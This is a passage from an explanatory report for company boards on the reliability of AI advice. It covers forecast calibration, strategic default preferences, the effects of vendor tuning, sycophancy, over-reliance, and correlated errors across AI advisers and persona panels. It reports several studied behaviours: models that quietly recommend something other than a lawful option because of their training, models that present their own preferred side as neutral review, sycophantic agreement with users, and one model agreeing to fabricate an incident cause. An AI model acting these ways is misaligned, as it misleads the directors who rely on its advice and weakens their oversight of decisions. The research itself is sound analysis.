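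| | GPT-4o | Past returns supplied to it | Actual next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 2.0% | 1.38% | 1.12% |
| Actual returns inside the 80% interval | 69.3% | 78.0% | – |

The 78.0% comes from using the 10th and 90th percentiles of past returns as the interval. Actual returns were above GPT-4o's high figure 19.3% of the time and below its low figure 11.4% of the time. Its forecasts for the average month were too high, yet it underestimated how often a stock would jump.

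People can be much worse at judging how sure to be. Chen and colleagues cite a survey in which finance chiefs gave 80% confidence intervals for the market's return, and the actual return fell within those intervals only 36% of the time.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and stock returns are unusually hard to predict, so these figures won't carry over to a current model's forecast of customer numbers. A board can still use the comparison with past records. A simple calculation gave better intervals than the model did, and a finance team could put the same calculation next to any AI forecast.

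### AI in forecasting tournaments

Recent systems do far better on questions about world events. ForecastBench continually tests AI forecasts against those of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in predicting such events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters by July 2026. On questions taken from prediction platforms, the leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

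The superforecasters' predictions date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment, the company that employs the superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the same weakness. Dominus (2026) adds that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or AI, had reliably beaten the market price supplied with the question.

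Between January and April 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus ran a live comparison of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions, such as the price of petrol in April. The professionals won by 1.25 points per question, a lead that chance could easily explain. A year earlier they had led by about 20 points. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

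The scoring punishes overconfidence severely. If one team gives 1% to an event that happens and the other gives 30%, the first team loses about 340 points on that question. The bots could hardly have come so close if they had often been wildly overconfident. But many of them search the news and combine several forecasts, which is much more work than asking a chatbot once.

### Why board questions are harder

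A board might ask whether an acquisition will pay for itself within five years. The Metaculus questions all had answers by May 2026, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far are mostly the shortest-term ones. So the evidence for good AI forecasting comes mainly from questions unlike the board's. The success of one company's acquisition also has no market price, so an AI system has no crowd forecast to start from.

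Board questions are also often too vague to score. Metaculus writes detailed rules for settling each question and still had to cancel 30 of 327. A forecast of "successful integration" in a board paper may have no such rules. If the board rejects the deal, nobody will find out whether the forecast was right.

Boards also get too few major forecasts to check quickly whether an AI system is overconfident. At four a year, collecting 20 would take five years, and by then the company would probably have replaced the system several times. Most boards don't keep a record of forecasts and outcomes, so a system can give overconfident 90% forecasts for years without anyone noticing.

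### Do the usual remedies work?

Asking for a probability helps somewhat, especially for comparing options. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical conjectures it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, state its probability for each, and attempt 87 of them. In pairs of one success and one failure, the success had the higher stated probability about 71% of the time. A board could use such probabilities to decide which claims to check first, even if it doesn't trust the exact figures.

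A confidence percentage can also be uninformative. In the stock-ranking contests, GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 73%, and Chen and colleagues found no evidence that using it made the forecasts more accurate. Telling the model to reason step by step or avoid human biases did not correct its optimism or its narrow intervals. Giving it a summary of the research on extrapolation worked better, but reduced its tendency to extrapolate by only about 30%. Telling a model to "be realistic" is therefore unlikely to help much.

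Sampling several answers has better support. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer a question twice, compare its answers, and decline to answer if they disagreed. This reduced wrong answers but also lost some right ones, a trade-off most boards should accept. The Metaculus results also support combining forecasts from different systems. The top two bots together beat the best one alone, teams of up to ten did about equally well, and larger teams did worse. However, the spread between forecasts is not a proper confidence interval, because the systems may share a wrong assumption.

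Recalibration uses a system's past accuracy to correct its confidence. One standard method, which *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) uses as a baseline, groups answers by stated confidence and replaces each figure with the measured accuracy of its group. If a system's 90% forecasts come true 70% of the time, the board reads 90% as 70%. The method needs many similar forecasts whose outcomes are known. If a system is underconfident about costs and overconfident about acquisitions, the two errors could cancel out in the overall figures, and a single correction would then fix neither.

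Testing the system on the company's old decisions can give misleading results, because the model may have learned the outcomes in training. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites evidence that telling a model to ignore later events does not make it forecast as if it didn't know about them. New forecasts are a safer test, and a company could start with monthly sales, cash balances and project completion dates, which can be checked soon. If a system is badly overconfident about next month's sales, the board has good reason to doubt its five-year forecast for an acquisition, though a good record on monthly sales would be much weaker evidence that the acquisition forecast is sound.

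## What unstated assumptions does the advice contain?

A hidden assumption is a premise that advice depends on but that neither the AI system nor the reader has stated. GPT-4o's stock forecasts, for example, depended on recent trends continuing. Advice can match every fact in a board paper and still depend on a hidden assumption, so checking it against the paper won't reveal the assumption.

Some of these assumptions come from the text a model learned from, some from the vendor that tunes and sells the model, and some from the wording of the question. The source of an assumption affects what a board can do about it. Directors can reword a question in a minute. They can avoid a vendor's choices only by switching vendors, and even that won't help much if all the vendors trained their models on similar text.

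### Fashionable strategy

A default preference is a system's tendency to recommend one kind of option whatever the circumstances. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, looked for such preferences in seven leading models. They gave each model seven choices, each between two broad strategies, such as automating jobs or using AI to help the people who do them ("augmentation"), and varied the company's circumstances.

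The models mostly gave the same recommendations, favouring augmentation over automation, the long term over the short term, and differentiation (offering something distinctive) over commoditisation (selling a standard product on price). The researchers call this "trendslop". Advice to differentiate could be an expensive mistake for a discount supermarket, whose business depends on low prices.

According to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, a summary of the study, the models differed noticeably on only one of the seven choices, whether to explore new business or exploit what the company already does well. When they didn't have to choose, they often recommended both, for example differentiation and low cost together. A board that gets this balanced-sounding answer still has to decide where to put the money.

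Better prompts did not help much. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* that the preferences often persisted when the researchers reworded the question or asked for pros and cons. Winsome Marketing says that more than 15,000 of the trials varied the prompts for ChatGPT-5 alone, so this result may not hold equally for all seven models. Describing the company in detail shifted the recommendations by about 11%, according to the newsletter AI Marketing Insights.

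The researchers attribute the preference to the training text, in which "augmentation" and "differentiation" have pleasant associations and "commoditisation" does not. That is plausible, but they tested commercial products that vendors had already tuned, so the experiment can't show how much of the preference came from the text and how much from the tuning.

### When is a steady preference a mistake?

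An adviser who always recommends the long term when forced to choose may be right to do so. Most companies may well benefit from thinking further ahead, and a scenario of a few sentences may give no reason to do otherwise. The preference is an error only where the facts favour the short-term option, as they would for a company with six weeks of cash left.

The published accounts of the trendslop study don't give a correct answer for each scenario. They therefore show that context had little effect on the models' recommendations, but not how often the advice was bad. The 11% figure doesn't show this either, because nobody knows how much the recommendations should have changed.

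*Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) avoided this difficulty by using a problem with a known best answer. A seller has to order stock before knowing the demand, and the best order depends on the profit from each sale and the loss on each unsold item. As people typically do, the models ordered too little when margins were high and too much when they were low. Because the best order was known, this steady tilt could be identified as an error, and it would cost the seller money. The models also shifted their orders toward recent demand more than people did.

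### What a vendor's tuning allows

Alignment training is a later stage of training in which the vendor steers a model towards aims such as safety, honesty and avoiding harm. A company that buys access to the model can change the prompt and supply its own documents, but it cannot undo the vendor's training.

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, proposes a way to measure the effect on business advice. The behavioural feasible set is the range of recommendations that a system can realistically produce within the vendor's constraints:

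F(x) = { p : D(p ‖ p₀) ≤ κ(x) }

Here x is the decision. The baseline p₀ gives the probability of each recommendation when the question is neutral, and p gives the probabilities after the company adds context or changes the prompt. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The limit κ(x) is the furthest the system can move from its baseline on that decision. The set F(x) contains every p within that limit.

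For a choice between two options, let p₀ and p be the probabilities of the option that the system favours at first. The distance is then:

D(p ‖ p₀) = p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))

To reverse the recommendation, the company has to push p below one half. The limit must therefore be at least as large as the distance to an even split:

κ_rev = ½ ln(0.5/p₀) + ½ ln(0.5/(1 − p₀))

This threshold is about 0.51 nats if the system initially favours an option 90% of the time, about 1.61 nats at 99%, and about 2.76 nats at 99.9%.

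A nat is a unit of information, somewhat larger than a bit. If someone reads the system's answers one by one to work out whether its behaviour has changed, one nat of evidence multiplies the odds that it has by about 2.7. If the system used to favour closure 90% of the time and now favours it half the time, each answer multiplies the odds by about 1.7 on average. If it used to favour closure 99% of the time, each answer multiplies them by about 5. A director would probably regard both starting points as firm recommendations, but the second is much harder to reverse.

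### Twenty business decisions

Park tested these ideas on 20 short business scenarios, each of which offered two options. Option A favoured profit, speed or convenience, while option B fitted vendors' published aims. In one scenario, contamination in a food factory is below the legal limit but rising. Option A is to continue production and monitor the contamination, and option B is to stop and find the source.

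Each model answered every scenario 50 times with neutral wording, then 50 more times under each of three kinds of pressure: shareholders were demanding cost cuts, the company was close to bankruptcy, or competitors had already chosen A. A reversal meant that a model favoured B with neutral wording but chose A more than half the time under pressure.

| Model | Scenarios where B led or tied at first | Reversals under pressure |
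|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

The two Llama rows are the most informative because the underlying model and the prompts were the same. The vendor's further training, which also taught the model to follow instructions, made B the usual answer and made that answer harder to change.

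The constraints also varied by subject. Neither GPT-5 mini nor Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed in any scenario about physical safety or honesty. On the welfare of third parties, such as a supplier's workers, GPT-5 mini reversed in 78% of cases and Claude in 11%. A company's choice of vendor may therefore change the advice it gets about its suppliers, even if nobody discussed suppliers when buying the software.

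Park suggests using the threshold to predict whether a system will change its recommendation. This worked fairly well within the tuned Llama model. Its recommendation reversed under at least one kind of pressure in two of the four scenarios with the lowest thresholds, and in none of the nine with the highest. The threshold worked less well across vendors. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku both chose B in every neutral run, yet one reversed 15 times and the other once. In four scenarios, the threat of bankruptcy moved GPT-5 mini from choosing B every time to never choosing it. Because the threshold measures only how far a system would have to move to reverse, and not how far it can move, a board has to change the facts and ask again to find out whether the advice depends on them.

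### Whose interests come first

In a second experiment, Park asked the two Llama versions to rank shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight decisions, including a cost-cutting programme and a factory relocation. After alignment training, the share of rankings that put shareholders first fell from 69% to 28%, while the share that put customers first rose from 8% to 42%.

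The model favored some groups over others both before and after the training. Park converted its rankings into weights and added up how far each group's weight was from an equal share. A model that gave the same ranking every time would score 0.40. The score fell only from about 0.32 to 0.30, so the training hardly made the weights more equal, though it did change which groups came first.

A board paper on cutting costs could inherit an unstated ranking of priorities. It might start with margins and treat service quality as a constraint, or do the reverse. Either approach would be reasonable, but the directors might prefer to rank the priorities themselves.

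### How much these experiments prove

Park told the models to answer with a single letter, so they could not say "it depends" or suggest a third option. The scenarios were two or three sentences long, and the models were small. Option B always came second, so the experiment cannot fully separate a preference for its content from a preference for its position.

The untuned Llama model is also an awkward comparison, because its answers were close to an even split and a small drift could count as a reversal. In a scenario about a promotion shortlist, its preference for B fell from 52% to 48% when competitors had chosen A, which looks more like indecision than flexible judgement.

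The most important weakness is that most of the pressures were not evidence. A demand for higher profits, for example, has no bearing on whether the food is safe. A good human adviser might also refuse to change the recommendation, so a low reversal rate could reflect either sound judgement or rigidity. A fairer test of rigidity would add a relevant fact, such as a laboratory finding that the contamination readings came from a faulty sensor.

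### The case for constraints

Some constraints are useful. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, told four models to invent the cause of an incident because a customer wanted a report within a week. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 objected and proposed an honest alternative. DeepSeek 3.2 complied, and its plan included firing an entire night shift. This was only one scenario, but a board is unlikely to want a system that management could talk into such a plan by describing a crisis.

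Problems arise when a legitimate decision conflicts with the vendor's aims. Park gives the example of an organisation that must by law allocate scarce medical resources by clinical criteria, but whose AI system will not endorse this because it was trained to avoid discrimination. If the system refuses openly, the organisation can use another method. It is more dangerous if the system quietly recommends something else in a board paper, because the directors may think the lawful option was considered and rejected on its merits.

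Park also suggests that organisations may hand their most contested decisions to AI because the system rules out some options and so spares everyone an argument. That would serve a board badly, because directors who disagree about safety and cost need to have the argument while they remain responsible for the result.

### Advice that leans towards the model's own choice

In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models that could answer in ordinary prose, using 220 questions with no agreed answer, ranging from public policy to choices between software tools. They made each model pick a side. Then, in fresh conversations, they asked the same questions as a user leaning one way or the other.

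AI judges scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favoured the side the model had picked. Suppose a reply scores +3 when the user leans towards that side and +1 when the user leans away from it. The average, 2, measures the influence of the model's own choice, and half the difference, 1, measures the influence of the user's leaning.

All six models argued either side at nearly full strength when the researchers asked for the best case for it. But they differed widely when the researchers described a user's leaning and asked for help thinking the question through. On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Ministral 14B mostly followed the user, while Grok 4.6 leaned towards its own choice. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B gave no verdict in about 88% of replies.

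A model may have a strong preference even when its reply gives no verdict. Muse Glimmer and Claude Sonnet 5 looked almost equally neutral in conversation, but when forced to choose on the same policy questions, Muse Glimmer took a strong position on 73% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 on 4%.

The lean often took the form of one-sided criticism. Replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when that position conflicted with the model's choice, and 16% of the time when it matched. Of the replies that criticised the user's position, 85% did not present any view as the model's own, so a director could easily mistake such a reply for a neutral review of the evidence.

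Pradhan and colleagues also found signs of the preference inside the three models whose internal workings they could examine. They reversed the advice in two of them by altering the internal activity associated with the preference. This is good evidence that the preference helped cause the advice in those two models, but it is not direct evidence about the closed commercial ones. The study also used AI judges and one prompt template for each situation, so the exact percentages may change with different wording.

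Because the models are good at arguing either side, a board can ask separately for the strongest case for a merger and the strongest case against it. This should produce two full arguments, whereas a request for advice may produce one argument and a few token objections.

### Agreement with the person asking

Sycophancy is a system's tendency to agree with the person asking, or to give them what they evidently want, at the expense of accuracy. It is almost the opposite of a default preference, because the advice changes depending on who asks. A chief executive who wants an acquisition and a finance director who doesn't can each get support from the same chatbot.

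*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats sycophancy as a sampling problem. Even if everything a chatbot says is true, it can select points that fit the user's view, and a reader who takes them for a fair sample of the evidence will become too confident.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured this selection with 1,510 people in the United States. Each person worked on ten of 30 tasks, such as dividing money between savings and shares. Participants first said which way they were leaning. In some tasks, they then discussed the decision with a chatbot for about three minutes before making a final choice. On average, 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the participant's leaning. When the researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, every model gave more support than opposition overall, with no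 clear trend since 2024.

The conversations nevertheless narrowed the gap between the choices of participants who had leaned in opposite directions, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with participants who had no chatbot. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the gap to grow. The gap probably shrank because the opposing points, though outnumbered, contained information the participants had lacked. Frequent chatbot users may also have learned to discount the flattery.

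The benefit depended on instructions that participants could not see. In one version of the experiment, these instructions told the chatbot to help people feel confident in their leaning. The share of supporting points rose to 77%, and the gap barely narrowed. The vendor of a board tool also writes hidden instructions for it, and directors may never have read them.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reached a gloomier conclusion. In its experiments on personal conflicts, sycophantic replies made people more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that this research compared a sycophantic chatbot with an unusually critical one rather than with no chatbot. The two results are compatible, because slanted advice can be better than no advice and still worse than balanced advice. A board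 usually has staff and outside advisers, so balanced advice is the more relevant comparison.

### How wording changes the answer

The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* found that a message's phrasing affects how sycophantic the reply is. The study used 440 prompt variations, according to Science in Parliament's *Why Asking Better Questions Can Improve AI Chatbot Answers*, and turning statements into questions reduced the bias towards agreement by 24%. "Is the Leeds office too expensive?" should therefore get a more balanced reply than "The Leeds office is too expensive."

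*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which asking "Are you sure?" led models to abandon correct answers. In another, an opinion had more effect when the user stated it in the first person than when the prompt attributed it to someone else. A chair who types "I think we should sell" combines several cues that make the system more likely to agree.

*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measured the effect of a suggestion by asking a model the same question with the suggestion and with its opposite. Across six models, more certain wording generally produced more agreement, and suggestions phrased as commands had the most consistent effect. Telling the models not to be sycophantic made them less so in some cases and more so in others.

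The researchers got much better results with a different method, which gave the model ten worked examples of considering what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite. On debate questions with confident suggestions, the sycophancy score for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 1.40 to 0.02. The score is logarithmic, so 1.40 means the model says yes about 25 times as often when the user suggests yes as when the user suggests no, and 0.02 means the two rates are almost equal. The method overcorrected Claude Haiku 4.5. It was also tested only on single-word answers, so it may work less well on a long strategic memo.

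*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) warns that the order of options in a prompt can also shape the advice. It studied repeated choices between options with uncertain rewards, and found that models turned small, accidental differences into stable preferences. If a board paper lists three bidders alphabetically, the first may gain an advantage unrelated to its bid. Reversing the list in a new conversation is a quick way to check for this.

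### Premises the system accepts

A question can also contain a false or unclear premise. Ozturk Birim and colleagues described a product meant to relieve loneliness worldwide and defined "broad market adoption" as 100 users in the first month. Three of the four models based their advice on that absurd target, and only Claude Sonnet 4.5 objected. A single scenario of this type is a poor guide to which vendor is best, but it shows that a bad target can end up in a finished recommendation.

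Their larger test used 30 management decisions with deliberately vague instructions, which management experts then clarified. An AI judge scored the advice from 1 to 5. The average score for respecting the decision's constraints rose from 3.15 with vague instructions to 4.53 with clear ones, but the score for how practical the advice seemed did not change significantly. Directors therefore can't rely on a clear action plan as a sign that the system understood what they wanted.

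### "How do we close this site?"

Suppose a manufacturer has a factory that reports a loss of £2 million a year. The chair asks the company's AI tool, "How do we close this site?" It replies with a sensible twelve-month plan covering staff consultation, redundancy terms, the lease and the announcement to customers. The board spends an hour debating whether to close the site in March or September.

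The factory's accounts include £3 million for its share of head-office costs. Head office will cost as much after the closure, so the factory adds £1 million a year to the group's profit. If its customers go elsewhere, closing it will cost perhaps £5 million in redundancy and lease payments and then leave the group £1 million worse off every year. Every statement in the plan may be correct, but the plan depends on the assumption that closure saves money.

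The plan also leaves out the other options. The company could sell the factory, sublet half of it, leave it as it is or drop the least profitable product. If management's paper doesn't mention them either, comparing the AI's reply with the board pack won't reveal them.

The wording is the main cause here, but other sources of assumptions can add to the problem. A vendor's tuning may tilt the advice towards generous redundancy terms, with no indication that this is a choice. A default preference for the long term may make the £5 million look like an investment in a simpler company.

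"Should we close this site?" is a better question, but closure is still the only option it names. The chair could supply the accounts and ask for the main options, including no change, with the strongest case for each. Someone could also ask in a separate conversation, "How do we keep this site open?" If the site loses £2 million in one reply and earns £1 million in the other, the directors need to settle that difference before they discuss closure dates.

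## How do directors, singly and as a group, respond to AI advice?

Advice with a missing condition or a hidden assumption does harm only if the board acts on it. Directors can over-rely on AI advice, following it when it is wrong, or under-rely on it, rejecting it when it is right. How often people agree with a system doesn't show which error they are making. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that someone who accepts everything from an accurate system will get good results even if they can't recognise a bad answer.

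### The Nvidia experiment

In the experiment closest to a boardroom, nearly 300 managers and executives saw a chart of Nvidia's recent share price and forecast the price in a month's time (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, *Research*, Harvard Business Review, 2025). Half then asked ChatGPT about the stock, while the other half discussed it in small groups. Everyone then made a second forecast.

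In *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), executives who used ChatGPT raised their stock price forecasts by about $5.11 on average, while those who discussed their forecasts in groups lowered them by about $2.20. The ChatGPT users' forecasts became less accurate, and the discussion groups' became more accurate. The ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a price with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence.

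The shifts in optimism and confidence are fairly convincing, because the study had hundreds of participants and allocated them at random. The result on accuracy is much weaker, because everyone was predicting the same price on the same day. If Nvidia had soared that month, the optimists' forecasts would have been more accurate, however many executives had taken part.

The ChatGPT users also worked alone, so the experiment can't separate the effect of using the chatbot from that of having no colleagues to talk to. A board would normally have both a chatbot and colleagues, and no group in the experiment did. The researchers suggest several causes, including ChatGPT's authoritative detail and people's fear of looking naive in front of peers. The best-supported cause is that ChatGPT extrapolated Nvidia's rising trend, since Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o did this with other stocks. The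 version in the experiment had no live market data, so a current tool that searches the news might give different advice.

### Following wrong advice

Puzzles with known answers measure over-reliance better. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants reasoning problems that tempt people towards a quick wrong answer. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one.

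PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people got about 46% of the problems right on their own, 71% when the chatbot was right, and about 31% when it was wrong. In the first study, people who opened the chat followed correct advice more than 90% of the time and wrong advice about 80% of the time, so they could barely tell the two apart. Their confidence rose even though roughly half the advice was wrong.

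These figures also show why over-reliance can seem harmless. Right advice raised accuracy by 25 points and wrong advice lowered it by 15, so the chatbot would raise average accuracy if it were right more than 37.5% of the time (15/(25 + 15)). If it were right 95% of the time and people behaved in the same way, their average accuracy would be 69%. But in the other 5% of cases, which might include the acquisition, they would still do worse than people without a chatbot. People may also check less as a tool improves, which would lead them to make even more errors in those cases.

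AI advice can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because the AI model they used nearly always got these wrong. Participants could decline any question. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of questions and people who could ask for AI advice declined 3%. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while the average confidence rating rose from about 30 to 76.

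Unrequested advice had the same effect. When it appeared automatically, participants declined to answer 1% of questions, compared with 35% without AI. A director who opens a board paper with an AI summary at the top is in a similar position.

Financial incentives made people with access to AI slightly more cautious about answering questions. Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants ten cents for a right answer, deducted ten cents for a wrong one and reminded them of this before every question. Those with access to AI then declined to answer 8% of questions instead of 2%, still far below the 41% among people without it. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) describes a stronger improvement in Shaw and Nave's research when participants got both a reward for accuracy and immediate feedback. Directors have plenty at stake, but they may wait years to learn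 whether an acquisition worked.

Film trivia is very different from strategy, so these effects probably won't be the same size in boardrooms. A board can say "I don't know" by sending a board paper back for more work, but that takes some courage in front of the executive who wrote it. A confident AI summary may make it even harder. Shaw and Nave also found that people with more trust in AI followed wrong advice more often, so the director keenest on a tool may be the wrong person to check it alone.

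### Ignoring good advice

People also reject AI advice that would have helped them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reviews research showing that managers often depart from algorithms' recommendations, and that people can lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. A director who finds one invented reference in a board paper may therefore dismiss a sound sales forecast in the same paper, even though a different model produced the forecast.

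NYU Stern's *Research Highlights* describes a live forecasting contest in which leading AI models significantly outperformed experienced people at predicting which new ventures would succeed. Directors who overrule that kind of forecast on instinct would probably make it less accurate on average.

### Do people and AI do better together?

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) provides the broadest evidence, combining 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it.

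But 171 of the results also measured the AI working alone. In these, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The same researchers had found a similar pattern in 2024, when most of the systems they studied were not generative.

The 2024 analysis, as summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, found that where people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. The combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. Presumably, people who know a subject well can pick out the useful parts of the advice, while people who know it less well override correct answers.

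A board rarely has data on whether its directors or its AI system are better at judging acquisitions, so it can't tell which result applies. The experiments also used tasks that researchers could score, which leaves out much of a board's work, such as deciding how much risk to take. Vaccaro and colleagues also caution that the results varied widely between experiments, and that AI agents selected the papers and extracted the figures, with only small human checks.

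Results were better when people and AI divided the work. This is only a correlation, but *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Showing people a model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right, but produced no significant gain when it was wrong. This difference did not appear when people worked on smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers. A board could divide work this way by having AI extract the terms of every supplier contract while directors decide which terms are acceptable.

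### Five directors and one summary

The errors described so far are made by individual directors. Having several members is supposed to let a board correct them, but this works only if the members don't all make the same mistake.

Suppose a paper contains a condition that would change the vote. Five directors each read the full paper, and each has an independent 20% chance of missing the condition. The chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125. Suppose instead that they all read the same AI summary and absorb everything in it, but the summary omits the condition 5% of the time. The chance that all five miss it is then 1 in 20.

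The summary cuts each director's chance of missing the condition from 20% to 5%, but it makes the board as a whole about 156 times as likely to miss it. The directors would have no reason to notice the added risk, because each of them is better informed than before.

| What the five directors read | How often all five miss the condition |
|---|---|
| All read the full paper | Once in 3,125 times |
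| Three read the summary, two read the full paper | Once in 500 times |
| Four read the summary, one reads the full paper | Once in 100 times |
| All read the summary | Once in 20 times |

The calculation overstates how reliable the directors are when they all read the full paper. They have similar backgrounds and all get tired late in a long paper, so their misses will overlap. The two middle rows may also be too optimistic, because the summary may drop the same kind of half-sentence that a tired reader skips. But even if all five full readers missed the condition once in 100 times, directors relying on the shared summary would still miss it five times as often. It is therefore very valuable to have even one director read the original.

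INSEAD Knowledge advises chairs to encourage directors to use the same language model for a few meetings, write their own prompts and compare notes. This is a sensible way to learn, and the different prompts will produce somewhat different answers, but the directors would still share any error that comes from the model.

Using several vendors helps less than it might seem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often agree even when both are wrong, and that this happens more with more accurate models. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, so a board that consults several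 models should look into a lone dissent before it counts votes.

A standard formula converts a group of similar advisers into the equivalent number of independent ones:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of advisers and φ is the average correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

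### Panels of AI personas

A board tool can also present several advisers that all run on one model. Business Chief's *Can AI Really Create the Perfect Board of Directors?* describes a chief executive who built a "fantasy board" of AI personas because his real board was limited to five people and their experience. The wish list included Taylor Swift and Oprah Winfrey, and AI wrote a 5,000-word profile of each member.

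A profile can change a persona's style and the points it emphasises, but all the personas share the same training and are usually given the same papers. If the model favours differentiation over low prices by default, the cautious finance expert and the celebrity will probably both recommend differentiation.

Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, had GPT-5.5 Chat judge whether evidence supported a claim in the roles of a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert. The three roles' errors were strongly correlated, and their second round of discussion mostly repeated the first. Rewriting the role descriptions did not fix this, since 49 of 120 test items stayed wrong under every version. The panel was 8.5 points more accurate than a single smaller model on one set of questions and 4.4 points less accurate on another.

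Discussion between copies of a model can make them more likely to agree on a wrong answer. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested three small open-weight models, comparing three copies that debated with three that reconsidered their answers separately. Debate improved accuracy by at most about one percentage point over a simple vote, but it made unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 points more common than separate reconsideration did. By the end of long debates, the three copies were worth roughly one independent opinion.

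The largest study of this false consensus comes from medicine. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined six systems in which AI agents play medical specialists and confer about a case. Across 14,400 cases, they recorded how the agents reached their answers:

- In 98% of cases, agents repeated their initial views when they should have re-examined the evidence.
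- In 43%, an agent failed to apply the specialist knowledge its role called for.
- In 29%, the final answer gave a role's authority more weight than the evidence.
- In 5%, an incorrect consensus suppressed a correct minority view.

Another AI system made these judgements, and it was somewhat too quick to find fault. In 400 cases that medical experts also reviewed, it raised 48 false alarms and missed six real failures. Diagnosis differs from strategy, so a board shouldn't expect the same percentages. But a board tool with "chief financial officer" and "risk officer" personas has the same basic design, and its users could easily give the financial persona extra weight on financial questions because of its title. Zhu and colleagues advise clinicians to treat a unanimous AI recommendation as a preliminary hypothesis, which seems right for directors too.

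Giving AI agents different information may help more than giving them different personas. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), agents kept their initial position in 92% to 97% of comparisons, and mixing models from different vendors changed what the agents said but hardly changed their positions. The paper suggests giving each agent different information but does not test this. A board could try it by giving one agent the customer complaints and another the accounts. Personas are still useful for generating arguments, as long as nobody counts each persona as a vote.

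### An AI board against six human boards

Some evidence also supports the use of AI in the boardroom. Stanislav Shekshnia of INSEAD and Valery Yakubovich of the Wharton School led an experiment that compared six boards of human executives with one board of AI agents. All the boards had the same agenda, and the two-hour meeting produced a transcript (Stern, 2026, *Aye, robot*). Independent human experts and AI assessors then rated the boards on eight criteria, including decision quality, use of facts, fairness of the process and the chair's performance.

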